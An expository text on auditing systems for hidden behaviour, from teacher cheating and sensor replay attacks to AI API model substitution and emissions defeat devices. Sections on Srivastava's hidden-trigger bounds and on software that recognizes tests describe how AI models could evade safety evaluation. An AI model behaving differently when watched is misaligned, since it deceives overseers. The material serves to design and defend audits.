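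The two explanations predict different scores the following year, because pupils keep much of what a good teacher taught them but gain nothing lasting from an altered answer sheet. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's gain among all classes in the same subject, grade and year, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest. If *g* is the rank this year and *h* is the same pupils' rank next year, their first indicator is *g*² + (1 − *h*)². A class ranked 0.95 and then 0.10 scores 1.71, compared with 0.91 for a class ranked 0.95 in both years.

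The other indicator comes from the answers themselves. It combines four measures:

- the block of identical answers to consecutive questions that was least likely to arise by chance
- how closely the pupils' answers agree across the whole test
- how much that agreement varies from question to question, since altered questions would stand out
- how far the class missed easy questions and got hard ones right, compared with other pupils who had the same total score

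Either indicator can be high by chance. The two were only weakly related in classes with ordinary answer patterns, but among the classes with the most suspicious answers, the share with a large rise and fall in scores climbed steeply. Jacob and Levitt used the weak relationship to predict how large that share would be without cheating, and attributed the excess to cheating. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms each year, though the result ranged from 3.4 to 5.6 per cent depending on where they set the cut-offs. The estimate assumes that in honest classrooms the relationship stays equally weak at the extremes, which the records alone can't confirm.

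They also altered real answer sheets to test what the method would detect. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, it flagged only 4 per cent of such classes. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it flagged just under 60 per cent. When they simulated the same gain from good teaching, it flagged 2 per cent. The method therefore misses most moderate cheating, which suggests that the true share was higher.

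In spring 2002 the school system let them check the inference directly. A few weeks after the normal test, more than 100 classrooms were retested under conditions that made cheating impossible. Most of the gain should survive if the pupils had learned the material, but disappear if someone had altered the answer sheets. The table gives average gains since spring 2001, in the test's standard score units.

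| Classrooms, as labelled before the retest | Reading, first test | Reading, retest | Maths, first test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Weak teaching, suspected of cheating | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Good teaching, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

In randomly chosen classrooms, the average gain fell only from 14.5 to 12.2 points, with both subjects combined. The maths results for the first and third groups give the cleanest comparison. Any class picked for an unusually large gain will tend to do less well the next time, but these two groups started with nearly equal gains, and one lost 10.7 points while the other lost 3.3. These averages over a few dozen classrooms support the method, but they don't prove that each flagged class had cheated or show how the cheating was done. Jacob and Levitt acknowledge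 that a teacher who altered the sheets and one who read out the answers could leave the same pattern.

### A secret signal in the input

Engineers face a similar problem when someone may be falsifying an industrial plant's sensor readings, as happened at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. In a replay attack, the intruder records the readings during normal operation and plays them back to the control room while interfering with the equipment. The abstract of a talk in CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar* compares this to burglars replaying old footage on a security camera. The attacker only needs to expect the plant to be running steadily, not to understand how it works. When the plant is running steadily, recorded readings look like live ones, so a detector that searches for abnormal readings finds none.

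In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a way to detect recorded sensor readings replayed as live ones. In this method, now called physical watermarking, the controller adds a small, secret random signal, the watermark, to its commands. The controller can then recognize a recording because it contains the plant's response to an old watermark instead of the current one.

A tank with one accurate temperature sensor shows how the test works. The controller aims for a fixed temperature, and all readings are deviations from it. With the controller's normal corrections, each deviation is half the previous one, plus the latest watermark value and some random disturbance. The controller can therefore predict the next reading as half the present one plus the watermark it has just sent. The residual *r* is the actual reading minus this prediction. If the disturbance has variance *σ*², the test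 statistic over the last *T* readings is

*g* = (*r*₁² + *r*₂² + … + *r*ₜ²) / *σ*², where *t* = *T*.

With a live plant, each residual is only the disturbance, so *g* averages *T*. If the disturbance is normally distributed, *g* follows the chi-square distribution with *T* degrees of freedom, which gives the alarm threshold for any chosen rate of false alarms. With a recording, each residual is an old disturbance plus the old watermark minus the new one. If the watermark has variance *s*², the residual's variance rises to *σ*² + 2*s*². Without a watermark *s* is zero, and the statistic behaves the same in both cases. (For a plant with several sensors, *r* is a column of residuals and each squared term becomes *r*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*r*, where *S* is their normal covariance matrix.)

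Suppose *σ*² and *s*² are both 1 and the controller examines 20 readings at a time. An alarm threshold of 37.6 gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of live windows. During a replay, *g* averages 60 and crosses the threshold about 90 per cent of the time. But the watermark also doubles the variance of the real tank's temperature. Halving the watermark's variance limits that increase to 50 per cent but lowers the detection rate to about 54 per cent.

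Much of the later research is about this trade-off. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (2018) measures the performance loss with LQG, the usual criterion for the controller, which adds up squared deviations from the target and the effort spent correcting them. It replaces the chi-square test with a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the readings are if they are live with how probable they are if they are replayed. For a given rate of false alarms, no other test of those two hypotheses detects more replays. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) describes the design problem as choosing the watermark that detects most while keeping the performance loss under a fixed limit.

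The calculation was easy for the tank because it is linear, but a watermark's effect is harder to work out in advance for nonlinear plants. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) gives a way to estimate both how well the watermark exposes an attack and how much control performance it sacrifices. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) extends the idea to controllers that rely on cameras, using a learned model to predict how the images should respond. All these tests assume that the attacker can only replay. *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* shows that an attacker who has also worked out a model of the plant can evade the original detector.

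### Checking which model a service runs

Many companies sell access to AI models that they didn't build. The customer's software sends a prompt to the company's API, an interface for other programs, and gets text back. The company can save money by quantizing the model, which means storing its weights less precisely, or by substituting a smaller one. The process claim is that the named model wrote the replies. One reply is weak evidence either way, because models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce many different answers.

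*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the claim as a statement about two probability distributions. The auditor collects replies to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted reference, such as a copy of the model that the auditor runs. The auditor then tests whether both sets of replies could have come from the same distribution.

The auditor measures the similarity of two replies to a prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token (a word or piece of a word). The test statistic, an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy, is the average similarity within the reference replies, plus the average within the service's replies, minus twice the average between the two sets. For example, if two replies from the same source match at 12 positions on average, and a reference reply and a service reply match at 10, the statistic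 is 12 + 12 − 20 = 4, ignoring a scaling factor. If the sources were the same, it would be close to zero. To set the threshold for judging the sources different, the auditor repeatedly draws both sets from the reference and records how much the statistic varies by chance.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about 10 replies to each, the test detected quantized and watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4 per cent, with false positives limited to 5 per cent. (A watermark here is a statistical pattern in the text that identifies its origin.) It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected every swap between different models except within Meta's Llama family, where it detected 75 per cent of swaps between the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

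The researchers then tested 31 services from nine companies in summer 2024, all offering Llama models. Because 16-bit weights are common and accepted, they counted a service as failing only if its replies differed from both the 16-bit and the 32-bit reference, and eleven did. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo, another company's model, did. But a failure shows only that the replies differ, and the cause could be deliberate cost-cutting, a software error or a setting that the provider ignored. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers disclose this and state that none of the providers knew of the research before publication.

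A dishonest provider can weaken the test by substituting the cheaper model in only some of its replies. If a tenth of the replies come from the substitute, the average features of all replies shift by a tenth as much as they would under full substitution. The statistic measures the square of that shift, so its expected value falls to a hundredth.

Later work focuses on this problem. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) makes resistance to such countermeasures a requirement for any audit method. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) scores each of the service's replies with the reference model and ranks it among the reference model's own replies to the same prompt. If the service is running the named model, every rank is equally likely, so a surplus of high or low ranks is evidence of substitution. In experiments where a service mixed in replies from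 a quantized model, the test detected this more often than the earlier methods it was compared with. However, the auditor needs full access to a copy of the named model, so the test can't be used on models whose weights are private.

*API-TAIL* (2026) adds that honest providers also differ from one another because they run the same model with different software and settings. An auditor with a single reference copy can mistake these differences for substitution. The paper therefore requires a false-alarm rate of at most 10 per cent for every honest provider in its evaluation, not just on average.

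### Rivals that nobody named

An auditor testing whether two distributions are equal still has to consider which rivals to tell apart, because the prompts and similarity measure determine which differences the test can detect. Suppose one model answers a prompt with AA or BB, equally often, and another answers with AB or BA. Two replies match at one position on average, whether they come from the same model or from different ones, so the statistic is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The models never give the same answer, but this measure would not reveal the difference however many replies were sampled. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because the measure works well for the changes they expected providers to make. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied their test to unofficial resellers of commercial models and found several discrepancies, but it warns that a pass does not certify a service, since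 the test covers only the replies it sampled.

A test separates only the rival explanations that somebody thought of, either directly or through the design of the measure. Before Pfungst's experiments, a commission of 13 experts examined Hans for trickery and correctly found none. But ruling out fraud did not rule out the true explanation, which was that the questioner was unknowingly giving Hans a signal.

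The lender's auditor can reduce this risk by asking people with different interests, including rejected applicants and programmers who have built similar software, to propose rival explanations. For each proposal, the auditor should record an input for which the proposal and the lender's claim predict different decisions, along with the actual decision. If matching decisions eliminate the rule against northern addresses and the rule against northern dock workers, the report can list both as eliminated. It can't extend the finding to a rule that also depends on another factor, such as the month of the application, unless somebody has tested that too.

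## Working out how many samples are needed

An auditor can't design a test for a hidden rule that nobody has thought of, but a random sample may include a case that triggers it. The sample size needed depends on how often the trigger condition occurs.

### The rule of three

Suppose the trigger condition holds in a share *p* of applications. A random application misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent ones all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit, this probability can be at most 0.05, so

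*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Conversely, if *n* random samples are all clean, the fault rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

If the lender's software has a rule about neighbourhoods that is active in 1 of 1,000 applications, the auditor needs 2,995 random applications for a 95 per cent chance that at least one activates it. The auditor also needs to submit a copy of each application with a different address, which makes 5,990 submissions in total. With 500 random applications, the chance falls to 39 per cent.

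| Share of applications in which the rule is active | Random applications for a 95% chance of a hit | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The auditor can save work by sampling the applications that the rule is most likely to affect. Suppose 1 application in 50 is close to the approval threshold and the rule affects only those. A rule active in 1 of 1,000 applications is then active in 1 of 20 borderline ones, and 59 borderline applications with their copies are enough. This smaller test would not detect the rule's effects on other applications.

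The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were above the bound, a test of this size would come out clean less than 5 per cent of the time. It isn't the probability that this lender's rate is below the bound, which also depends on how likely a hidden rule was before the test.

### Sampling a fixed set of records

Financial auditors usually sample from a fixed set, such as last year's payments, and don't draw the same item twice. When they expect errors to be rare, they can use discovery sampling, which looks for at least one error. According to AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition*, its main inputs are the confidence level, the lowest unacceptable error rate and the population size.

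If *D* of *N* records are faulty, a sample of *n* misses all of them with probability

C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* records from *N*. With 6 faulty records among 65, a sample of 24 misses them all 5.4 per cent of the time and a sample of 25 does so 4.6 per cent of the time, so 25 is the smallest sample that gives 95 per cent confidence. A US audit rule in the Code of Federal Regulations set the same figure for populations of 41 to 65, with a maximum tolerable error rate of 10 per cent. For every population of 66 or more it set 29, which is also the answer for an unlimited population.

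Population size matters more when there are few faults. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 3 faulty decisions among 3,000, the auditor has to check 1,895 decisions. If only one is faulty, the auditor has to check 2,850.

Samples as small as 29 are suitable for finding fairly common faults. HUD OIG (2011), the inspector general's office at the US housing department, tells its auditors to accept no exceptions in the sample but allows an exception rate of 5 to 10 per cent in the population. If a rule is active in 1 of 1,000 applications, a random sample of 29 has only a 3 per cent chance of including an application in which it is active.

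The formula for a fixed set applies to an output claim. For a process claim, the 3,000 old decisions are only a sample of what the software does, so the auditor should use the rule of three even after checking all of them.

### Software that lives depend on

Some systems have to be so reliable that testing can't confirm they are reliable enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered systems such as aircraft controls, for which the permitted probability of failure has typically been between 10^−7 and 10^−9 for a mission of 1 to 10 hours. At 10^−9 for a 10-hour mission, the mean time to failure is about 10^10 hours, so a single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and testers can rarely afford more than ten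 copies. To be 95 per cent confident that the system meets the requirement, they would need a test three times as long with no failures.

Testing faster than real time helps only with slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing takes 1.3 years instead of the 1.14 million. But a flight controller handles ten or more inputs every second, so testing it at that speed would save no time.

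Testers can also remove faults as they find them and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli did this for a program whose failure rate fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input over the first six repairs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Another hope was to copy hardware engineering, where spare components take over from failed ones. Separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system uses the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, the system then has a failure probability of about 10^−8 per hour, and each version needs no more than a few months of testing.

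This calculation depends entirely on the versions failing independently. Without that assumption, according to Butler and Finelli, the failure probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100 per hour. To find out where it lies, testers would have to measure how often the versions fail together, which would take as long as testing the whole system. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failures. Testers who took this as evidence of independence would calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10^−10 per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

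In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than they would be if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give two reasons. Teams make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each of two versions fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the rest. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If the versions failed independently across all inputs, both would fail on 1 input in a million. But both fail on 1 in 10,000, even if their failures are independent within the hard inputs.

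Testing can verify more modest requirements. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the software that helps to shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. Testers need about 46,000 trials without a failure to be 99 per cent confident that it fails in no more than 1 of 10,000 emergencies, and engineers ran a test of that size. The original safety assessment had weaker evidence because its tests weren't statistically representative of real emergencies, and experts had accepted a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 instead of the 1 in 10,000 first required.

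### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how likely a system that has not yet failed is to keep running without failure. They assumed an observer who initially considers every failure rate equally plausible. After the system has run for a period *t*₀ without failure, this observer should give it a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of running for a further period *t* without failure. The probability is one half when the two periods are equal, so after 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. It has a 10 per cent chance of surviving the next 9,000.

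By the same reasoning, after 3,000 clean samples at the lender, there is an even chance that none of the next 3,000 applicants will trigger a hidden rule. If 60,000 people apply in a year, the chance that none of them will trigger one is below 5 per cent. This is consistent with the rule of three, because a rate just under 1 in 1,000 would still affect almost 60 of those applicants.

An observer with earlier evidence can start from a more favourable belief. The probability then becomes

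((*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))^*a*,

where *a* and *b* describe the starting belief and work roughly like *a* failures seen in *b* hours. Suppose the requirement is an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the system has run for 1,000 hours without failure. An observer with *a* = 0.11 and *b* = 837 would conclude that it meets the requirement. But this observer would have given it a 46 per cent chance of surviving a million hours before any test at all, so the test contributed very little.

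Such a strong starting belief is hard to justify. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, an observer who began with no opinion of it should give the next project a 1 in 12 chance of failure, which is far too high for an aircraft. A mathematical proof of correctness may contain mistakes, and the formal description it applies to may not match the real software and its surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini expected a combination of such evidence to support stronger claims, but not dramatically stronger ones.

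The lender's auditor must also allow for the possibility that there is no hidden rule, which a belief spread evenly over all rates gives no weight. Two auditors with the same data can reach different conclusions about this if they disagree about how rare a hidden rule would be. Suppose both start out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that no rule exists. The first thinks that a rule, if there is one, is equally likely to affect any share of applications. After 3,000 clean samples, this auditor should be 99.97 per cent sure that there is no rule, because nearly all the rules considered plausible would have shown up. The second thinks that any rule would affect about 1 application in 100,000, and should move only from 50 to 51 per cent after the same samples.

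Experience with ordinary software lends the second auditor some support. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. But those faults were accidental, and a lender that deliberately uses a neighbourhood rule would presumably want it to affect more than a handful of customers.

Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought their basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but this shifted the doubt to the test equipment and the program that judges whether each output is correct. They said the limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated depends on the system and the available evidence, and corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. If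 they rewrote the original paper, they would put more emphasis on confidence in a claim, and they saw advantages in estimating the probability that software has no faults.

*Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013) challenged the requirement for ultra-high reliability. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) summarizes Bishop's argument that one can put an upper limit on the expected number of accidents, because outside safeguards can stop a failure from becoming an accident and engineers correct faults once they appear. This argument supports using software whose reliability nobody has confirmed. It works only where someone notices the failures, and an applicant rejected because of their address would probably never learn the reason.

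### Triggers that are rare in tests and common in use

So far, the trigger has been equally common in testing and in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, examines AI models for which this is false. One example is a self-driving car tested on few snowy roads and then sold to someone who lives where it snows constantly. The symbols are:

- *m*, the number of test inputs
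- *ε*, the probability that a test input contains the trigger
- *δ*, the probability that an input in use contains it
- *L*, the difference in average loss between inputs with and without the trigger, where loss measures harm from 0 to 1

The evaluator wants to estimate the model's risk, meaning its average loss in use. Srivastava compares a safe model with one that behaves identically except when the trigger is present. Their risks differ by at least *δL*. With probability (1 − *ε*)^*m*, the test contains no trigger and gives no information about which model it is. Whatever method the evaluator uses, the expected error for at least one of the two models is therefore at least

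(*δL*/4)(1 − *ε*)^*m*.

The factor of 4 arises because an evaluator with no useful information picks the wrong model at least half the time, and a wrong choice puts the estimate off by at least half the gap between the risks.

Suppose the trigger appears in 1 of 100,000 test inputs (*ε* = 0.00001) and 1 of 20 inputs in use (*δ* = 0.05), the evaluator runs 10,000 tests (*m* = 10,000), and *L* is 1. Then *δL*/4 is 0.0125 and (1 − *ε*)^*m* is about 0.905, so the error is at least about 0.011. If the safe model causes no harm, its risk is 0 and the other model's is 0.05. An evaluator who can't tell them apart does best to report 0.025, which is wrong by 0.025 either way, more than twice the formula's minimum.

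For a 95 per cent chance of meeting this trigger, the evaluator needs about 300,000 test inputs but only 59 random inputs from actual use, where the trigger is far more common.

An adaptive evaluator chooses each input after seeing the earlier answers. Srivastava scatters the trigger inputs at random, so that every new query has the same probability *ε* of hitting one however the evaluator chooses it. The worst-case error is then at least (*εL*/4)(1 − *mε*). This bound is only about 0.000002 in the worked case, because randomly scattered triggers are as rare in use as in tests. It therefore doesn't rule out that choosing inputs helps when triggers have a recognizable pattern, as when an evaluator thinks to test the car in snow.

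Srivastava also considers an auditor with a probe, a detector that reads the model's internals and reports whether the trigger is present. Its quality *γ* is the share of triggers it detects plus the share of ordinary inputs it correctly passes, minus 1. A probe that is right 90 per cent of the time on both has a *γ* of 0.8. To estimate the risk to within *ε*_R, with probability *η* of missing by more, the paper gives a sufficient sample of

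(18 / (*γ*²*ε*_R²)) ln(12/*η*)

inputs from use, and as many again from testing. The rarity of the trigger in tests, *ε*, doesn't appear in the formula. But the auditor needs inputs from use, and a great many of them. With *γ* = 0.8, a tolerance of 0.01 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives about 1.5 million of each. If the auditor can score the model's outputs in use directly, a plain average over about 18,400 of them gives the same guarantee.

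The proof of the probe result also has problems. It replaces one version of the bound with another partway through, and its correction for the probe's mistakes is sometimes wrong. For example, if a probe never raises a false alarm but misses half the triggers, the correction doubles the estimated loss on trigger inputs.

Srivastava argues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model could hide a trigger that no evaluator with realistic computing power could find through queries, even if every input in use contained it. The paper is a preprint about worst cases, and Srivastava states that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models contain such triggers.

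### When the arithmetic fails

The rule of three needs random samples, and the lender's auditor has no list of real applications to draw from. The auditor can invent applicants using public statistics on income, debt and employment, but the bound then applies only to the invented population. If the lender chooses 3,000 past decisions to hand over, the rule gives no bound, because the lender could leave out decisions that reflect badly on it.

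The samples must also be independent. Suppose the auditor writes 30 basic applications and makes 100 small variations of each. If a hidden rule depends on something the variations leave unchanged, such as the occupation, either all 100 versions trigger it or none do. The auditor effectively has 30 samples, and the bound is about 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000. A set of 10,000 questions for an AI model has the same weakness if they all come from a few templates.

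Software that stores information from earlier inputs causes a similar problem. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system in critical equipment and has logs of 100 million hours without failure. Because the system's memory links one hour to the next, they count each run from start-up to shut-down as a single sample. The client may therefore have far fewer samples than hours.

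Ladkin and Littlewood further require that inputs in future use have exactly the same distribution as those in the record. Their example is software with a maintenance mode that a special combination of inputs switches on. The operating records contain no such combination, but a new customer's equipment happens to send it now and then, and each time the software stops doing its job. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software didn't depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

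It is usually impossible to establish an exact match, but Srivastava gives a way to bound the error from a near match. If the probability of every possible group of inputs differs by at most *τ* between the sampled population and actual use, the estimated risk is off by at most *τL* plus the sampling error. With a *τ* of 0.01, a rule that is absent from the sampled population could still affect 1 in 100 real applicants. An auditor ruling out faults at 1 in 1,000 therefore needs a *τ* well below 0.001, which is close to the exact match that Ladkin and Littlewood require.

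The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every failure. If the auditor notices only half of them, the lender's test needs 5,990 random applications instead of 2,995.

The count of clean samples restarts after a repair. If the 2,000th application exposes a hidden rule and the lender removes it, the 1,999 earlier results apply only to the old version. Littlewood recommends treating repaired software as new, because a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it fixes. The auditor then needs 2,995 clean samples from the repaired version to support the same claim.

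## Checking whether the system behaves differently under test

The sample sizes worked out so far are valid only if the lender's software treats the auditor's applications like anyone else's. If it can recognize them as tests, a larger sample may add very little information about how it treats other applicants.

Suppose the hidden rule affects 1 in 1,000 applications, but the software turns it off for any application it recognizes as a test. If it recognizes 90 per cent of the auditor's applications, each independently, the rule affects only 1 in 10,000 of them. To have a 95 per cent chance of triggering the rule at least once, the auditor then needs about 30,000 random applications instead of 3,000. If the software recognizes 99 per cent, the auditor needs about 300,000, and if it recognizes all of them, no number is enough.

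In practice, a lender rarely recognizes each test application independently, because the applications usually have something in common. If they all come from one internet address, a lender that knows the address can recognize them all. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the lender knows it, the auditor has at least a 30 per cent chance of missing the rule, whether the test has 3,000 applications or 3 million. The auditor needs observations from outside the test conditions, as Santos-Grueiro's theorem implies.

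### Recognition and overfitting

A system can also do better in tests than in use without detecting that it is being tested. *Catching Defeat Devices* (Bernard, German and colleagues, 2019), a report for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, assumes that car makers optimize for the official test. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful gases, which can be limited by feeding cooled exhaust gas back into the engine. A manufacturer may fit a cooler just large enough for the gentle driving in the official test. On a steep hill, the cooler reaches its limit and NOx rises, although the car has not detected that the test is over. This is overfitting, meaning that the design suits the test conditions better than the conditions of use.

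An overfitted car and a car with a test-recognizing switch both have low emissions under test, so the official results don't distinguish them. Outside the test, an undersized cooler should make emissions rise gradually as the engine works harder, while a switch should make them jump when some sign of the test disappears, even if the engine works no harder than before. Bernard and colleagues treat it as clear evidence of a switch if emissions rise when the car leaves the test conditions and stay high after it returns to them. An undersized cooler would recover as soon as the load fell.

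A jump in emissions shows which condition the software responds to, but the programmer's motive may still be disputed. Regulators define a defeat device as a change in engine settings that raises emissions in normal driving, unless it is needed for cold starts, safety or preventing damage. European manufacturers have often claimed the damage exemption, for example to justify reducing exhaust recirculation in cool weather. Regulators also disagree about overfitting. According to Bernard and colleagues, American authorities would probably count an undersized cooler as a defeat device, while European ones probably would not.

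### Volkswagen

In an official laboratory test, a technician ties the car down with its driven wheels on rollers and drives it through a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. Europe's schedule at the time, the New European Driving Cycle, lasted 20 minutes and began with a cold engine in a room at 20 to 30 °C. Volkswagen's software tracked the distance travelled over time and compared it, second by second, with the official cycles. The two didn't match on the road, so the software reduced the emission controls there.

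Volkswagen stood to gain from making its cars behave differently under test. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, explains that hot combustion with plenty of oxygen reduces a diesel engine's soot but increases its nitrogen oxides (NOx), and that tuning the engine for fuel economy also increases NOx. From model year 2007, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cut the permitted NOx by more than 90 per cent.

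The discovery began with some diesel cars in Europe that passed their emissions tests but emitted much more on the road. The ICCT wanted to show European governments whether diesels could be clean in real driving, and in 2013 it had three of them tested in the United States. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions with a portable analyser while driving them around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco in varied traffic, terrain and weather. WVU Today, the university's news service, reports that one Volkswagen exceeded the US limit for NOx by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. A BMW met its targets, which suggests that a diesel could comply on the road.

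High emissions on the road could also come from a broken exhaust system. The California Air Resources Board therefore tested the cars in the laboratory as part of the same project. A car that passes there but fails on the road probably has working equipment that it doesn't fully use.

Routine checks had found nothing. Manufacturers ran their own tests on cars already in use, and the EPA tested a few dozen more each year at its laboratory in Michigan. Testing thousands on the same rollers would not have helped, because the software would have detected the test cycle each time. European governments, which relied more on testing cars before sale, also missed the fault. Regulators already knew about defeat devices. In 1973 the EPA had accused Volkswagen of using one, and in 1998 it had accused seven makers of heavy-duty engines of doing the same.

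The ICCT passed its results to both American agencies and alerted Volkswagen. The company first blamed a software problem and said a voluntary recall would fix it. According to Bernard and colleagues, Volkswagen added another defeat device while it was proposing remedies. This device responded to the position of the steering wheel, which isn't turned when a car is tested on rollers. On 18 September 2015 the EPA issued a notice of violation and said Volkswagen had admitted installing the software in nearly half a million American cars, whose uncontrolled emissions were 10 to 40 times the standard. The worldwide total was reportedly 11 million. Independent researchers later found the relevant functions in the engine firmware.

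A week after the notice, the EPA told manufacturers that it might require additional tests to look for defeat devices. By 2019, Volkswagen had paid more than 25 billion dollars in fines and remedies in the United States.

### Changing one feature at a time

When a car passes in the laboratory but fails on the road, testers need to find out which of the many differences between the two settings matters. Bernard and colleagues introduce laboratory conditions on the road and road conditions in the laboratory, ideally changing one feature at a time. They run the first road test before any laboratory test, in case the laboratory triggers a mode that lasts into the next drive. They keep the instruments separate from the car's own computer as far as possible, because the software could also react to a connected plug.

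The table gives their laboratory results for a Mercedes C200 diesel, for which the limit was 0.080 grams of NOx per kilometre.

| Test | NOx (g/km) | What normal controls should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Official test, cold start at 23 °C | 0.068 | A result under the limit |
| Reverse gear engaged beforehand, steering wheel turned, seat belt fastened, rear hatch closed, diagnostic plug removed | 0.077 | No change |
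| Room at 14 °C | 0.052 | Little change |
| Air conditioning on | 0.122 | A small rise |
| Different driving on the day before | 0.408 | A small effect at the start |
| Warm engine, restarted after 30 to 45 minutes off | 0.038 | A fall |
| Warm engine, left idling before the test | 0.202 | A fall |

To save time, the researchers changed the reverse gear, steering wheel, seat belt, hatch and plug together. They would have tested each one separately if emissions had changed. Emissions stayed under the limit, so the researchers found no sign of a simple switch tied to any of these features.

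The largest increase came from changing the preparation. Before an official test, the car drives the fast part of the cycle three times and then stands overnight. The researchers replaced this with ten-minute periods at several steady speeds. The next day, the car's emissions were normal in the slow part of the test but rose sharply in the fast part, and the total was five times the limit. The researchers ruled out the self-cleaning of the soot filter as a cause. They ran this test only once because the laboratory wasn't free for a repeat, so the result needs confirmation.

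The C200's high emissions in the idling test are suspicious because a warm engine should pollute less. In American tests, diesel NOx after a warm start averaged 15 per cent of the amount after a cold start. One innocent explanation is that idling had cooled the catalyst, the part of the exhaust system that breaks down NOx. The researchers doubted this because a similar Mercedes, the C180, also had high emissions when restarted within 20 minutes. But the C180 may have different settings, and the researchers couldn't measure the C200's catalyst temperature because the sensor hadn't arrived in time.

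Bernard, Muncrief and colleagues (2017), in *Post-Dieselgate governments' testing campaign in Europe and defeat-device screening techniques*, describe a further test of a Euro 6 diesel, approved under Europe's latest emission standard. When they repeated the warm test from idling with the speeds raised by 2 km/h, emissions rose to more than six times the limit. Driving slightly faster puts slightly more load on the engine, which can explain some extra NOx at the engine, but not why the exhaust treatment went from removing most of the NOx to removing less than 30 per cent.

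Sometimes a system behaves differently when only the time since the start has changed. The researchers drove the C200 around a track for 14 identical laps at an air temperature of about 13 °C. By the third lap, roughly when the official test would have ended, emissions had fallen to 11 per cent above the limit. They then rose to about eight times the limit in the last three laps, although the engine and exhaust temperatures had been steady since lap three. This suggests that the car used a timer or rationed the urea solution it injects to break down NOx. A full tank would last until the next service only if the car used less than about 1.27 litres per 1,000 km, and its average during the test levelled off at around 1.3.

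Other results were ambiguous. On a city cycle with sharper acceleration, the C200's emissions per kilometre were three times those in the city part of the official test. This could mean that the car switches its emissions control strategy outside the test, or that its emissions control system is too small for hard driving. The procedure's last step is to ask the manufacturer for an explanation, but only an authority can insist on an answer. The researchers therefore call their findings suspected defeat devices.

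### Europe's on-road test

In 2017 Europe began to require an on-road test, called Real Driving Emissions (RDE), before approving a new type of car. Software that looks for rollers or the old speed schedule gains nothing on this test. But the on-road test has recognizable features of its own, and Bernard and colleagues list several that software could use:

- The drive has to begin in town, continue on rural roads and end on a motorway.
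- The analyser changes the pressure in the exhaust pipe and may hang from the trailer hook.
- Satellite navigation could identify known test routes.
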